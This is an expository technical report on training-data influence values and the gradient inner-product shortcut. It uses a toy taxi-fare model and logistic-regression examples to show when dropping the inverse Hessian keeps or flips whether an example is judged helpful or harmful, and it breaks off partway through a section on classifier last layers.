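# Gradient inner products as a stand-in for influence values, and when their sign can be trusted

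## Helpful and harmful training examples, and the influence value

An influence value estimates how much one training example helped or hurt a machine-learning model. It approximates the change in the model's error on new data from deleting that example and training again. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets. Koh and Liang (2017) applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Researchers have since used influence values to find mislabelled data and to study which texts contribute to a language model's answers.

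The full calculation needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every model parameter, which is infeasible to compute for a large network. Many people therefore leave out the matrix and use only the inner product of two gradients, taking a positive result to mean that the training example helps and a negative one to mean that it harms. This takes much less computation, but leaving out the matrix sometimes makes the sign wrong.

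### Loss, gradient and Hessian in a small example

For example, a model might predict the price of a taxi ride as θ euros per kilometre, where θ is its only parameter, the number that training adjusts. The training set has four rides. Ride A covered 1 km and cost €1, ride B covered 1 km and cost €3, and the other two each covered 2 km and cost €4.

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Here it is half the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. The gradient is the slope of the loss, or how fast the loss rises as θ rises. For a ride of x kilometres and price y, it equals x(θx − y). In a model with many parameters, the gradient is the list of these slopes, one per parameter.

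Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from some value of θ and repeatedly steps against the gradient of the average training loss. At θ = 0 that gradient is −5, so θ increases. With steps of 0.2 times the gradient, θ moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. At θ = 2 the average gradient is zero and no small change in θ improves the fit, but the gradients of single rides can still be nonzero. Ride A has a gradient of +1, so a lower θ would reduce its loss. Ride B has a gradient of −1, and the two long rides, which are fitted exactly, have gradients of 0.

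The rate at which the gradient changes with θ also matters. This second derivative, or curvature, is 2.5 in the taxi model. With many parameters, it becomes a square matrix called the Hessian, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves in every direction.

A validation set is data held out of training to test the trained model. Suppose it contains a single 2 km ride that cost €3. The trained model predicts €4, so the validation loss is 0.5. The validation gradient is the gradient of that loss with respect to the parameters, averaged over the set when there are several examples. Here it is 2.

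### The leave-one-out effect

If we delete ride A and retrain, the best θ rises to 2.11 and the validation loss rises by 0.247. If we delete ride B instead, θ falls to 1.89 and the validation loss falls by 0.198. These changes are the leave-one-out effects of the two rides. Ride A is helpful because removing it raises the validation loss, and ride B is harmful because removing it lowers the loss. Ride B can be harmful even if nothing is wrong with it as data, since the labels depend on the validation ride. If that ride had cost €5, ride A would have been harmful and ride B helpful.

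Measuring this effect directly takes one retraining per example. Koh and Liang used a set of 55,000 handwritten digits, which would require retraining even a simple classifier 55,000 times. For a language model, even one retraining may take too much compute. Two runs on identical data can also differ in validation loss just because of the random seed or data order, and this retraining noise easily hides the effect of one example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, reports that measuring one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes at least on the order of 1/σ² trained models, and n/σ² for all n examples, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

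### Deriving the influence value

Koh and Liang's way round this is to ask what happens when an example's weight changes by a tiny amount, which calculus can settle without any retraining. Write R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, and θ̂ for the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. Training then minimises

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. The minimum shifts from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ, and the task is to find Δ.

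At a minimum the gradient is zero. Writing ∇ for "gradient of", the new minimum must satisfy

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.

For a small ε the shift Δ is small too. Close to θ̂ the first term is roughly ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, because the Hessian H is the rate at which the gradient changes. But θ̂ was itself a minimum, so ∇R(θ̂) is zero and only HΔ survives. In the second term the shift makes a difference only of order ε², which Koh and Liang drop. With g for the gradient of the loss on z at θ̂, this leaves

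HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and so Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹g.

The last step is the chain rule. If v is the validation gradient, a small shift Δ changes the validation loss by the inner product vᵀΔ, which is −ε vᵀH⁻¹g. Deleting z amounts to taking away its share of the average, so ε = −1/n, and the two minus signs cancel:

leave-one-out effect ≈ (1/n) vᵀH⁻¹g.

The factor 1/n is the same for every example and doesn't affect the sign or ranking, so most authors leave it out and call vᵀH⁻¹g the influence value. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a whole validation set by averaging over its members, which only requires replacing v with the average validation gradient.

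For ride A, the formula gives 2 × (1/2.5) × 1 = 0.8, or 0.2 after dividing by four. The true effect is 0.247. For ride B, the formula gives −0.2, and the true effect is −0.198. These estimates are decent given that deleting one ride removes a quarter of the dataset.

The remaining gap comes from two straight-line approximations, one for how the parameters move and one for how the measured loss responds. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes deletion as a finite step along a path of changing weights, which the formula replaces with these approximations. As a result, the estimate for a group of examples is always the sum of the separate estimates. The actual effect of retraining without the group can differ from that sum. For example, deleting either of two near-copies can do little harm, while deleting both does real damage.

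### What the inverse Hessian contributes

In the taxi model, H⁻¹ is just division by 2.5. Its effect is easier to see if we add a second parameter, a surcharge for airport rides, and suppose that only three rides in a thousand go to the airport. The average loss barely curves along the surcharge, since the surcharge doesn't affect the loss on the other 997 rides. Deleting one of the three airport rides may therefore change the surcharge a lot, because only two others remain to determine it, while deleting one ordinary ride hardly changes the price per kilometre, which is still determined by hundreds of others.

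Koh and Liang call this the "resistance" of the other training points. Curvature is high in directions where those points strongly resist a move, and H⁻¹ shrinks the part of the gradient that lies there. It magnifies the part that lies in directions they hardly constrain.

The Hessian H has eigen-directions, usually mixtures of parameters, along each of which it acts as multiplication by a single number, the eigenvalue or curvature. If vᵢ and gᵢ are the parts of the two gradients along the i-th eigen-direction and hᵢ is the curvature there, the influence value is the sum of vᵢgᵢ/hᵢ over all directions. Dividing by a positive curvature cannot change the sign when there is only one parameter, but with several, some terms may be positive and others negative, and the weights 1/hᵢ can then determine the sign of the sum, as they did for some of Koh and Liang's handwritten digits.

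### Where the assumptions fail, and damping

The derivation assumed that the average loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, and that the model's parameters are at that point. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction there (the Hessian must be positive definite), or H⁻¹ may not exist. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters meets these conditions, and the formula works well for it. Among the 55,000 digits, Koh and Liang took the 500 training images with the largest influence on one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

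*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways in which neural networks break the conditions. First, a network with more parameters than its data can determine has many equally good minima, so some directions have no curvature and there is no single new minimum. Second, developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, so the average gradient is not zero and some curvatures may be negative. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum, H⁻¹g still captures the part of the parameter shift that is specific to the example. It omits a shift common to all examples, which the model would have made anyway with more training. Actual retraining can include that common shift, so the sign of the measured effect may differ from the influence value's for reasons unrelated to the example.

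The standard fix for bad curvatures is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. With λ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 1 keeps almost the same weight, while the weight of a direction of curvature 0.0001 drops from 10,000 to about 99. A flat direction gets a weight of 100 instead of an infinite one. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that a small λ does not fix strongly negative curvature, so practitioners also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix ignores the curvature of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters and never has a negative eigenvalue under the usual losses.

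Damping has the same effect as penalising the model for moving away from its trained parameters, so the damped formula estimates the result of retraining with that penalty. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) measured how much this and other departures from ordinary retraining matter. They trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, deleted randomly chosen examples one at a time, and compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss. The correlations ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when the networks were retrained from scratch, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when retraining continued from the trained parameters.

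The estimates matched a third target, the proximal Bregman response function, much better, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.99. This function gives the result of removing an example's pull while keeping the model close to its old parameters and its old predictions on the training data. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence values in neural networks accurately estimate this result rather than the effect of deleting an example. That seems right, but someone who wants to know the effect of deletion still lacks a reliable estimate of it. Their experiments used only 20 deletions per network, so the individual correlations are rough.

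Koh and Liang had reported a much better result for a network, a correlation of 0.86 with retraining. But their network had just 2,616 parameters, they tested the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence, and they retrained from the existing parameters. Large effects are easier to predict than those of examples drawn at random. Later assessments have agreed more with Bae's results, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, states that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

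### The cost of the inverse

Even where H⁻¹ is well defined, forming and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations for p parameters and n examples. A network with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. But influence values can be computed without the full inverse, by computing H⁻¹v once, where v is the validation gradient, and then taking its inner product with each example's gradient.

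LiSSA, the method Koh and Liang favoured, builds up H⁻¹v by repeatedly multiplying by Hessians computed on small random samples. This often takes thousands of rounds, each needing at least as much compute as a gradient. EK-FAC treats each layer of the network separately, approximates its curvature with two much smaller matrices, and then corrects the eigenvalues. Grosse and colleagues used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

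Approximating the Hessian more faithfully does seem to help. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) compared successively cruder approximations on small networks trained on 8-by-8-pixel digits, and the more faithful ones consistently gave better influence scores.

### Which way the sign points

The same example can have a positive score in one paper and a negative score in another. Koh and Liang's basic quantity is the effect of giving an example *more* weight, −vᵀH⁻¹g. More weight on ride A lowers the validation loss, so this helpful ride scores −0.8. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) starts from the effect of removing an example, and its formula scores the same ride +0.8.

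| | Ride A (helpful) | Ride B (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting convention, −vᵀH⁻¹g | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Removal convention, vᵀH⁻¹g | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Removal convention, divided by n = 4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Actual leave-one-out effect | +0.247 | −0.198 |

The choice of what to measure can also flip the sign. Grosse and colleagues add weight to an example, as Koh and Liang do, but for language models they measure the log-likelihood of a text. Log-likelihood rises when the loss falls, so a helpful example has a positive influence value again. Ye and colleagues note a similar conflict in sign between Koh and Liang and TracIn, a 2020 method that follows an example's effect through training and subtracts the later loss from the earlier one.

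From here on, this report uses the removal convention for both influence values and inner-product scores, so helpful examples are positive and harmful ones are negative. You can check which convention unfamiliar code uses by scoring a training example against itself, as if it were the validation set. Removing an example should raise the loss on that example, and gᵀH⁻¹g is positive when all curvatures are positive, so a negative score means the code uses the opposite sign.

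## What the inner product of two gradients measures

The inner-product score of a training example is vᵀg, the sum of the parameter-by-parameter products of its gradient g and the validation gradient v. In the trained taxi model, ride A scores 2 × 1 = 2 and ride B scores 2 × (−1) = −2. These signs match the leave-one-out effects. Two arguments support expecting such a match, one based on the influence value and the other on a single step of training, but neither guarantees it.

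### Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix

*Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* (Yang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) replaces H⁻¹ in the influence value vᵀH⁻¹g with the identity matrix, which leaves vᵀg. Along the eigen-directions of H, this removes the division by hᵢ from each term vᵢgᵢ/hᵢ, so flat directions get no more weight than steep ones.

One argument for using the inner product in place of the influence value relies on damping. If the damping constant λ is much larger than every curvature hᵢ, every weight 1/(hᵢ + λ) is close to 1/λ. The damped influence value is then close to vᵀg/λ, so it has the same sign as the inner product vᵀg unless both are near zero, and computing the Hessian adds little. With a damping penalty this strong, the retrained model barely moves, and deleting an example amounts to undoing one small gradient step on it. This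 argument doesn't show that the inner product agrees with the influence value under light damping.

### One gradient step on the example

The second argument asks directly what such a step does. With step size η, also called the learning rate, a step on one example moves the parameters from θ to θ − ηg. Expanding the validation loss around θ gives

change in validation loss ≈ −η vᵀg + ½η² gᵀH_v g.

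H_v is the Hessian of the validation loss, a different matrix from the Hessian H of the training loss. The first term comes from the slope. If the score is positive, validation loss starts to fall as the parameters move against g. The second term comes from the curvature along the step and grows with the square of the step size, so a long enough step can increase validation loss even when the score is positive.

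In the taxi model, H_v is 4. A step of size 0.1 on ride A lowers θ from 2 to 1.9 and the validation loss by 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.18. A step of size 1 takes θ to 1, which is as far below the validation ride's ideal price of 1.5 as the starting value was above it, so the loss is unchanged. A step of size 1.5 raises the loss by 1.5. Ride A's positive score therefore correctly predicts a lower validation loss only for step sizes below 1.

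In general, when the curvature along the step is positive, the two terms balance at

η = 2vᵀg / gᵀH_v g,

and a positive score means help only below that value. This limit is exact for a quadratic loss. For other losses, let c be the largest curvature of the validation loss anywhere along the step. Help is then certain if the length of the step, η‖g‖, is less than 2‖v‖cos φ / c, where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The safe length shrinks as the gradients approach a right angle, and also as the validation gradient itself gets smaller.

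A negative score is safer to act on than a positive one. If the validation loss is convex along the step, it never drops below its tangent line, so the change is at least −η vᵀg. When the score is negative, this bound is positive for every step size, so the step always raises the loss. A step of size 0.1 on ride B raises it by 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22, and longer steps raise it more. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses everywhere. A neural network's loss can curve downwards along a step, in which case a positive score guarantees that the step lowers the loss, but a long step on an example with a negative score may lower it too.

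### The next step, the whole run and retraining

The question of whether an example is helpful can be about the next training step, all the steps that used the example, or a new model trained without it, and the answers can differ in sign.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends the one-step argument to a whole training run. Its method, TracIn, credits an example with the fall in loss at each step that uses it. If each step uses one example, the credits of all examples add up to the total fall in loss over the run. TracIn then replaces the true fall at each step with its first-order estimate, η vᵀg, computed with the parameters at that step. When a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's credit is 1/b of its own η vᵀg.

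On a small digit classifier, the estimates for whole steps correlated at 0.978 with the true changes in loss. That is good support for the first-order approximation, although it concerns batches and not single examples. Following every step is impractical in a long run, so the usual form of TracIn adds up the products at k saved checkpoints:

TracIn score = η₁v₁ᵀg₁ + η₂v₂ᵀg₂ + … + η_k v_kᵀg_k.

The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints. Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores proponents and those with negative scores opponents.

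This total can have the opposite sign from the leave-one-out effect. Suppose we train the taxi model from θ = 0 for five steps of size 0.2, which brings θ to 1.94. In the first step all four rides increase θ, ride B more than ride A, and the validation loss falls steeply. Over the five steps, the first-order credits come to 0.95 for ride B and 0.40 for ride A. But if we repeat the five steps without ride B, the final validation loss is 0.11 lower. Ride B's TracIn score reflects its contribution to the fall in loss, but the other rides increase θ anyway, and ride B only moves it further past 1.5.

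Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution*, study how leaving an example out of one step changes the final validation loss when training otherwise continues as before. This effect connects the single step with retraining. Later steps partly undo the change in parameters. In the formula they start from, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, each later step multiplies that change by I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian for that step's batch.

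For the taxi model at its minimum, with steps of size 0.2, this factor is 1 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Leaving ride A out of the last step raises the validation loss by about 0.1. Leaving it out of the step before that raises the loss by 0.05, and the effect keeps halving with each earlier step. Over a long run these effects add up to 0.2, the same value the influence formula gave for deleting ride A.

The same is true with many parameters. The series

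η[I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …]

adds up to H⁻¹ if all curvatures are positive and the steps are small enough for training to converge. The inner product corresponds to the first term, the effect of the last step. The influence value also includes all the earlier steps, discounted for what later training undid. In a steep direction, later steps soon erase an example's effect. In a flat direction the effects of many steps pile up, which is where the weight 1/hᵢ comes from.

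Researchers disagree about which effect matters. Pruthi and colleagues consider removal the worse test for datasets with near-copies, since deleting a single copy shows almost no effect. But Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simfluence* that TracIn's idealised form tends to credit whichever copy came first in training, while influence functions split the credit evenly. Removal seems the right test for someone deciding whether to delete an example. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who build on TracIn in *LESS*, accept that TracIn's kind of influence "does not permit counterfactual reasoning".

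### Other versions of the score

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021, first published in 2019) had already used an inner product of gradients at a single trained model. It measures how similar two inputs are to a network by how much a training step that changes the output for one also changes the output for the other. It uses gradients of the network's output rather than the loss because labels can be wrong, and at convergence the remaining loss gradients point in random directions that reflect label noise. The score therefore doesn't measure whether training on one input helps or harms the prediction for another. Rides A and B are both 1 km long, so they are identical under this score. The inner product of loss gradients gives them opposite scores only because the model's price is too high for one and too low for the other.

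*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) derives the inner product from game theory. The Shapley value divides a joint result among participants by averaging what each one adds to the groups it could join. In-Run Data Shapley applies this to every training step, with the examples in the batch as participants and the change in validation loss as the result, and sums the values over the run. If the change in loss is approximated to first order, an example's exact Shapley value for one step is η vᵀg, as in TracIn. Here η includes the division by batch size. The paper's own formula has a minus sign because a rise in loss counts as positive there. The connection to Shapley values doesn't make the score more accurate, because to first order an example adds the same amount to every group, so any way of averaging gives the same answer.

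Their second-order version subtracts ½η² gᵀH_v s, where s is the sum of all gradients in the batch. This lowers the credit of examples that push the parameters the same way as the rest of the batch, such as near-copies. The version is exact for the taxi model because the model's loss is quadratic. Over the five steps above, it gives ride A 0.33, ride B 0.49 and each long ride 1.65, which add up to the full 4.12 fall in validation loss. Ride B's credit is smaller than before but still positive.

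Examples in a batch also interact, so a negative score guarantees harm only for a step on that example alone, even when the validation loss is convex. Suppose a batch contains only rides A and B, and the trained taxi model takes a step of 1.5 times the sum of their gradients. Ride A alone would move θ from 2 to 0.5, but with ride B included, θ stays at 2. Ride B therefore lowers the validation loss after the step from 2 to 0.5, even though its score is −2.

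In tests on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, Wang and colleagues found relative errors generally below 10% for the first-order approximation and below 4% for the second-order one. They measured errors on random subsets of each batch and discarded 20% of the results as outliers, because a true change near zero inflates the relative error. The sign is also most in doubt when the change is near zero, so these figures help little in estimating how often the sign is wrong.

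Yang and colleagues use only the model at the end of training and call their score IP, for inner product. They avoid TracIn's sum over checkpoints because conflicting values from different checkpoints may cancel. They write that IP may miss the exact influence value but gives "a reliable indication of the polarity of influence", meaning its sign. They reason that an example with a high product is similar to the validation set, and that training more on such examples tends to lower validation loss. This is close to the one-step argument, and it supports a claim about training slightly more on an example. It doesn't establish the effect of deleting an example, which also changes how the remaining data affect the model. The support for their claim therefore comes mostly from their experiments with mislabelled data, and they warn that the score can fail on under-trained models.

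### Adam and the LESS correction

The one-step argument assumes that parameters move against the raw gradient, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of past gradients and another of their squares, and it moves each parameter in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second. If u is the resulting update direction, the change in validation loss is −η vᵀu to first order, and vᵀu can have a different sign from vᵀg.

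For example, take a model with two parameters, a validation gradient of (1, 1) and a training gradient of (3, −1). Their inner product is +2. Suppose that recent gradients had a typical size of 10 for the first parameter and 0.5 for the second. Dividing the training gradient by these sizes gives (0.3, −2), and the inner product becomes −1.7. This rescaling alone, without the running average of past gradients, changes the example from helpful to harmful. Other optimizers rescale gradients in other ways, so *OptiSelect* (2026) treats each as having its own geometry of influence.

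LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, selects fine-tuning data for a target task and uses u in place of g. This is circular because u depends on Adam's running averages, which depend on the data the model has already seen, and that is the data LESS is meant to choose. Xia and colleagues therefore first train on a random 5% of the data for four passes, save a checkpoint after each pass, and use the running averages from this warm-up. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library for such scores, notes that an exact correction needs the optimizer's state at the step that used the example, so the correction has to be computed during training.

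LESS also divides by the lengths of both vectors, which makes each term a cosine. In the paper's data, shorter answers had larger gradients, and the plain inner product favoured them so strongly that the selected data trained worse models. The division can't change the sign at any one checkpoint, but it changes how much each checkpoint counts, so the sign of the total may change.

The Adam correction is better suited to ranking examples than to reading their signs. Adam's first running average commonly uses a setting of 0.9, so nine-tenths of the old average carries over into each update. This part is the same for every candidate example and can push all the scores up or down together, so a positive score no longer means the example itself helps. LESS is fairly safe from this problem because it only picks the highest-scoring 5%.

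Results differ on how much ignoring Adam matters. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, used the plain gradient formula anyway, and found the scores useful. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, compared scores with the true effects of single Adam steps. Scores from the plain formula had a correlation of 0.84 with the true effects, and scores from their Adam version had a correlation of 0.999. They also report a correlation of 0.11, but that figure compares scores from two separate runs with different optimizers, so it doesn't isolate the formula's error.

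The gap was wider when Deng and colleagues looked at how leaving an example out of one training step changed the result at the end of training. On GPT-2 with a learning rate of 0.00005, their AdamW formula had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the measured effects, compared with 0.43 for the formula that assumes plain gradient descent. Both formulas include the effect of later steps, so the comparison tests the optimizer correction, not the bare inner product. Rank correlation also measures only how well a formula orders the examples, and the order can be good even if the zero point is wrong.

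### What the score costs

Once the gradients are available, scoring n examples in a model with p parameters takes on the order of np operations. Yang and colleagues timed this on CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small training images with human labelling errors. IP took 0.03 seconds, roughly 250 times faster than LiSSA (7.67 seconds) and 750 times faster than EK-FAC (22.54 seconds).

These times exclude the time to compute the gradients, which all three methods need and which took another 65 seconds in total for the validation and training data. Including it brings the totals to about 65, 73 and 88 seconds, and the advantage shrinks to factors of 1.1 and 1.3. The large speed-ups therefore matter mainly to someone who already has the gradients or wants to reuse them many times.

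For language models, computing the gradients takes most of the time. Xia and colleagues needed 48 hours on one A100 GPU to compute them for about 270,000 examples at four checkpoints, and less than a minute to select data afterwards. They trained only small add-on matrices, which have less than 2% as many parameters as the model, and used random projection to compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving inner products. They could reuse the compressed gradients, which took up 17.7 GB, for any new target task.

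Wang and colleagues compute the inner products without forming the gradients. In a linear layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input a and the error signal b that backpropagation sends to the layer, so the inner product of two such gradients is (a₁ᵀa₂)(b₁ᵀb₂). Ordinary training already computes these vectors, so adding the validation example to the batch gives every score in a single backward pass. The first-order version ran almost as fast as normal training and the second-order version took about twice as long, while computing each gradient separately was more than 30 times slower. Ding and colleagues' version for Adam kept about 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2. However, the validation data must be ready before training starts, and anyone who chooses it later has to use saved checkpoints instead.

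## When leaving out the Hessian keeps the sign and when it reverses it

Along the Hessian's eigen-directions, the inner-product score and the influence value add up the same products, except that the influence value first divides each product by the curvature:

inner-product score = v₁g₁ + v₂g₂ + … + v_p g_p

influence value = v₁g₁/h₁ + v₂g₂/h₂ + … + v_p g_p/h_p

A product vᵢgᵢ is negative when the two gradients have opposite signs along direction i. Dividing a product by a positive curvature changes its size but not its sign. So if every curvature is positive, the totals before and after division can differ in sign only because the relative sizes of the products change.

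### Cases in which the signs must agree

If all curvatures equal h, the influence value is the score divided by h. This happens, for example, in linear regression when the features average zero, are uncorrelated and have the same spread.

The signs also agree if no two products have opposite signs, since reweighting them then can't change the sign of the total. This includes the case where the gradients are parallel, because if g is c times v, every product is c times a square and has the sign of c. A training example identical to the only validation example therefore counts as helpful under both measures.

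Usually some products are positive and others negative. Let P be the sum of the positive products and N the total size of the negative ones, so the score is P − N, and suppose the score is positive. The influence value is lowest if all the positive products lie in the steepest direction and all the negative ones in the flattest, so it is at least P/h_max − N/h_min. A positive score therefore has the right sign whenever P is more than k times N, where k = h_max/h_min is the condition number. For a negative score, the same rule holds with P and N swapped.

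### How one flat direction can reverse the sign

Take a model with two eigen-directions, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1. The validation gradient is (1, 0.5) and the training example's gradient is (1, −0.5). The products are 1 and −0.25, so the score is 0.75 and the example looks helpful. But the influence value is

1/10 − 0.25/0.1 = 0.1 − 2.5 = −2.4,

which makes the example harmful. The positive product is four times the size of the negative one, but the condition number is 100.

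If the losses are quadratic and the dataset is large, the influence value is accurate. Deleting the example from a dataset of n examples moves the parameters by about (0.1, −5)/n. The combined loss on the other examples rises quickly in the steep direction, so the parameters barely move that way. They move 50 times as far in the flat direction, and this movement lowers the validation loss.

Damping brings the two curvatures closer together in relative terms, and enough of it changes the sign:

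| Damping λ | Condition number after damping | Damped influence value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −2.4 |
| 0.01 | 91 | −2.17 |
| 1 | 10 | −0.14 |
| 3.2 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | +0.025 |
| 100 | 1.1 | +0.0066 |

The sign changes at λ = 3.2, where the damped condition number has fallen to 4 and equals the ratio, in magnitude, of the positive product to the negative one. Stopping training early can change the sign of the same example similarly.

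### How large a cosine guarantees the sign

Finding P and N requires computing the eigen-directions, and people use the score to avoid that computation. The cosine score needs only the two gradients, but it gives a weaker guarantee.

Scale both gradients to length 1, which doesn't affect any sign. P − N is then the cosine, c. P + N is the sum of the absolute products, which can't exceed 1 for two vectors of length 1 (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). For a positive c, it follows that N is at most (1 − c)/2 and that P/N is at least (1 + c)/(1 − c). The sign is safe if this is greater than k, which rearranges to

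c > (k − 1)/(k + 1).

For negative scores, the absolute value of the cosine must exceed the same threshold. The threshold is 0.5 for a condition number of 3, 0.82 for 10, and 0.98 for 100.

*The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces* (Lin and Sinnamon, 2012) proves a more general theorem about how far a change of inner product can alter an angle. The theorem implies that no lower threshold would work for every pair of gradients. In the worst case, the two unit gradients have equal components along the steepest direction, opposite components along the flattest, and no other components. The two-direction example is such a case. Its cosine is 0.6, so leaving out the Hessian keeps the sign only for condition numbers below 4.

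The guarantee also has a geometric meaning. The influence value is the inner product of g with H⁻¹v, so its sign depends on how far H⁻¹ turns the validation gradient v. *Antieigenvalue Analysis, New Applications* (Gustafson, 2015) describes a theory of the vectors that a matrix turns most. If H has positive eigenvalues and a condition number of 100, H⁻¹ can turn v by at most 79 degrees. Any g within 11 degrees of v is then less than 90 degrees from H⁻¹v, so the influence value is positive.

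### Cosines and curvatures in real networks

Networks rarely come close to meeting the guarantee. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, estimated the largest curvature of five image and language models, using the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. They used a damping of 5 to illustrate their method. If the flattest directions have almost no curvature, the required cosines are:

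| Model | Parameters | Largest curvature | Cosine needed with damping of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (images) | 11 million | 270 | 0.964 |
| ResNet-50 (images) | 25 million | 470 | 0.979 |
| OPT (text) | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.987 |
| Llama-1 (text) | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.994 |
| Mistral (text) | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.998 |

Measured cosines can be far smaller. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, trained a student network only on images of random noise, to imitate a teacher on three extra outputs that had nothing to do with digits. The student still learned to classify handwritten digits. At each step, they compared the gradient of the student's loss on held-out digits with the gradient of its imitation loss. Over 100 runs, the cosine between the two gradients averaged 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps.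 At that average, the guarantee applies only if the largest curvature is at most 1.5% larger than the smallest. The imitation gradients came from batches of 1,024 noise images, so this average is only a rough guide to cosines for single examples.

Even when the cosine is small, the sign can be right and the effect important. Kitkana and Arora also removed the part of each imitation gradient that pointed along the digit gradient, whenever the two were positively aligned. The student's accuracy on digits then fell from 55% to 10%, no better than chance, while it imitated the teacher as well as before. Many tiny positive products had added up to a large effect. But this experiment tested the effect of training steps, so it doesn't show whether the signs would match those of deletion.

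The guarantee also assumes the worst possible arrangement of the products. Suppose instead that a model has very many directions, half with a curvature of 10 and half with 0.1, and that the products are random, average zero and have the same spread in both halves. The cosine is then close to zero and the condition number is 100, so the guarantee does not apply. But the score and the influence value still have the same sign about 75% of the time. Failing the test therefore leaves the sign uncertain, and how uncertain depends on whether the steep and flat directions tend to disagree, as they do in some common models.

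### Why a handwritten 7 can harm another 7

Koh and Liang found such a case in one of the simplest classifiers. They trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, with the pixel values x as features and labels y of −1 or 1. The model gives label y the probability σ(yθᵀx), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gradient of the loss on an image is −e·y·x, where e is the probability the model gives to the wrong label. For a training image x and a test image x_t, this gives

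inner-product score = y_t y · e_t e · x_tᵀx

influence value = y_t y · e_t e · x_tᵀH⁻¹x.

Pixel values are never negative, so x_tᵀx can't be negative, and the probabilities e and e_t are positive. The sign of the score therefore depends only on whether the labels match. When Koh and Liang picked a 7 as the test image and left out H⁻¹, every training 7 came out as helpful and every training 1 as harmful.

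With H⁻¹ included, many of the training 7s were harmful. To the model, one was so different from the test image that training on it made the model less confident that the test image was a 7. Other test images showed a similar pattern. Koh and Liang compared the scores here with influence values, not with retraining. But their separate test on all ten digits showed that influence values closely match retraining in logistic regression, so the 7s probably were harmful.

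An example with two pixels shows how leaving out the Hessian can reverse the sign. Suppose the pixels are usually dark together, so that the Hessian has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 off it. The test 7 has pixel values (1, 0) and the training 7 has (0.5, 1). Their inner product is 0.5, but x_tᵀH⁻¹x is −0.83. Giving the training 7 more weight moves the parameters along H⁻¹x, which is (−0.83, 1.67). This raises the weight of the second pixel and lowers the weight of the first. Raising both would also fit the training 7, but it would change the predictions more for the many images in which both pixels are dark. The test 7 has only the first pixel, so the model gives it a lower score for being a 7.

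This problem affects non-negative features in general. The Hessian of logistic regression is a positively weighted average of products of feature values, so none of its entries is negative. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, such a matrix has an eigenvector of greatest curvature whose nonzero entries all have the same sign. The images' feature vectors therefore all point the same way along that direction, which raises their inner products, and the inverse Hessian shrinks this shared part. Negative contributions to the inner products can come only from the flatter directions, to which the inverse Hessian gives more weight.

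### The last layer of a classifier

Like Koh and Liang's model, the last layer of many image classifiers takes inputs that are never negative. Networks such as ResNet apply a function that replaces negative values with zero (ReLU), average the results, and pass them to the last layer as features. People often calculate scores on this layer alone to save computation.

As in any linear layer, the score splits into one factor for the error signals and one for the inputs. For the last layer of a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, the error signal d is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With a for the features, the score of a training example for one validation example is

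(d_vᵀd)(a_vᵀa).

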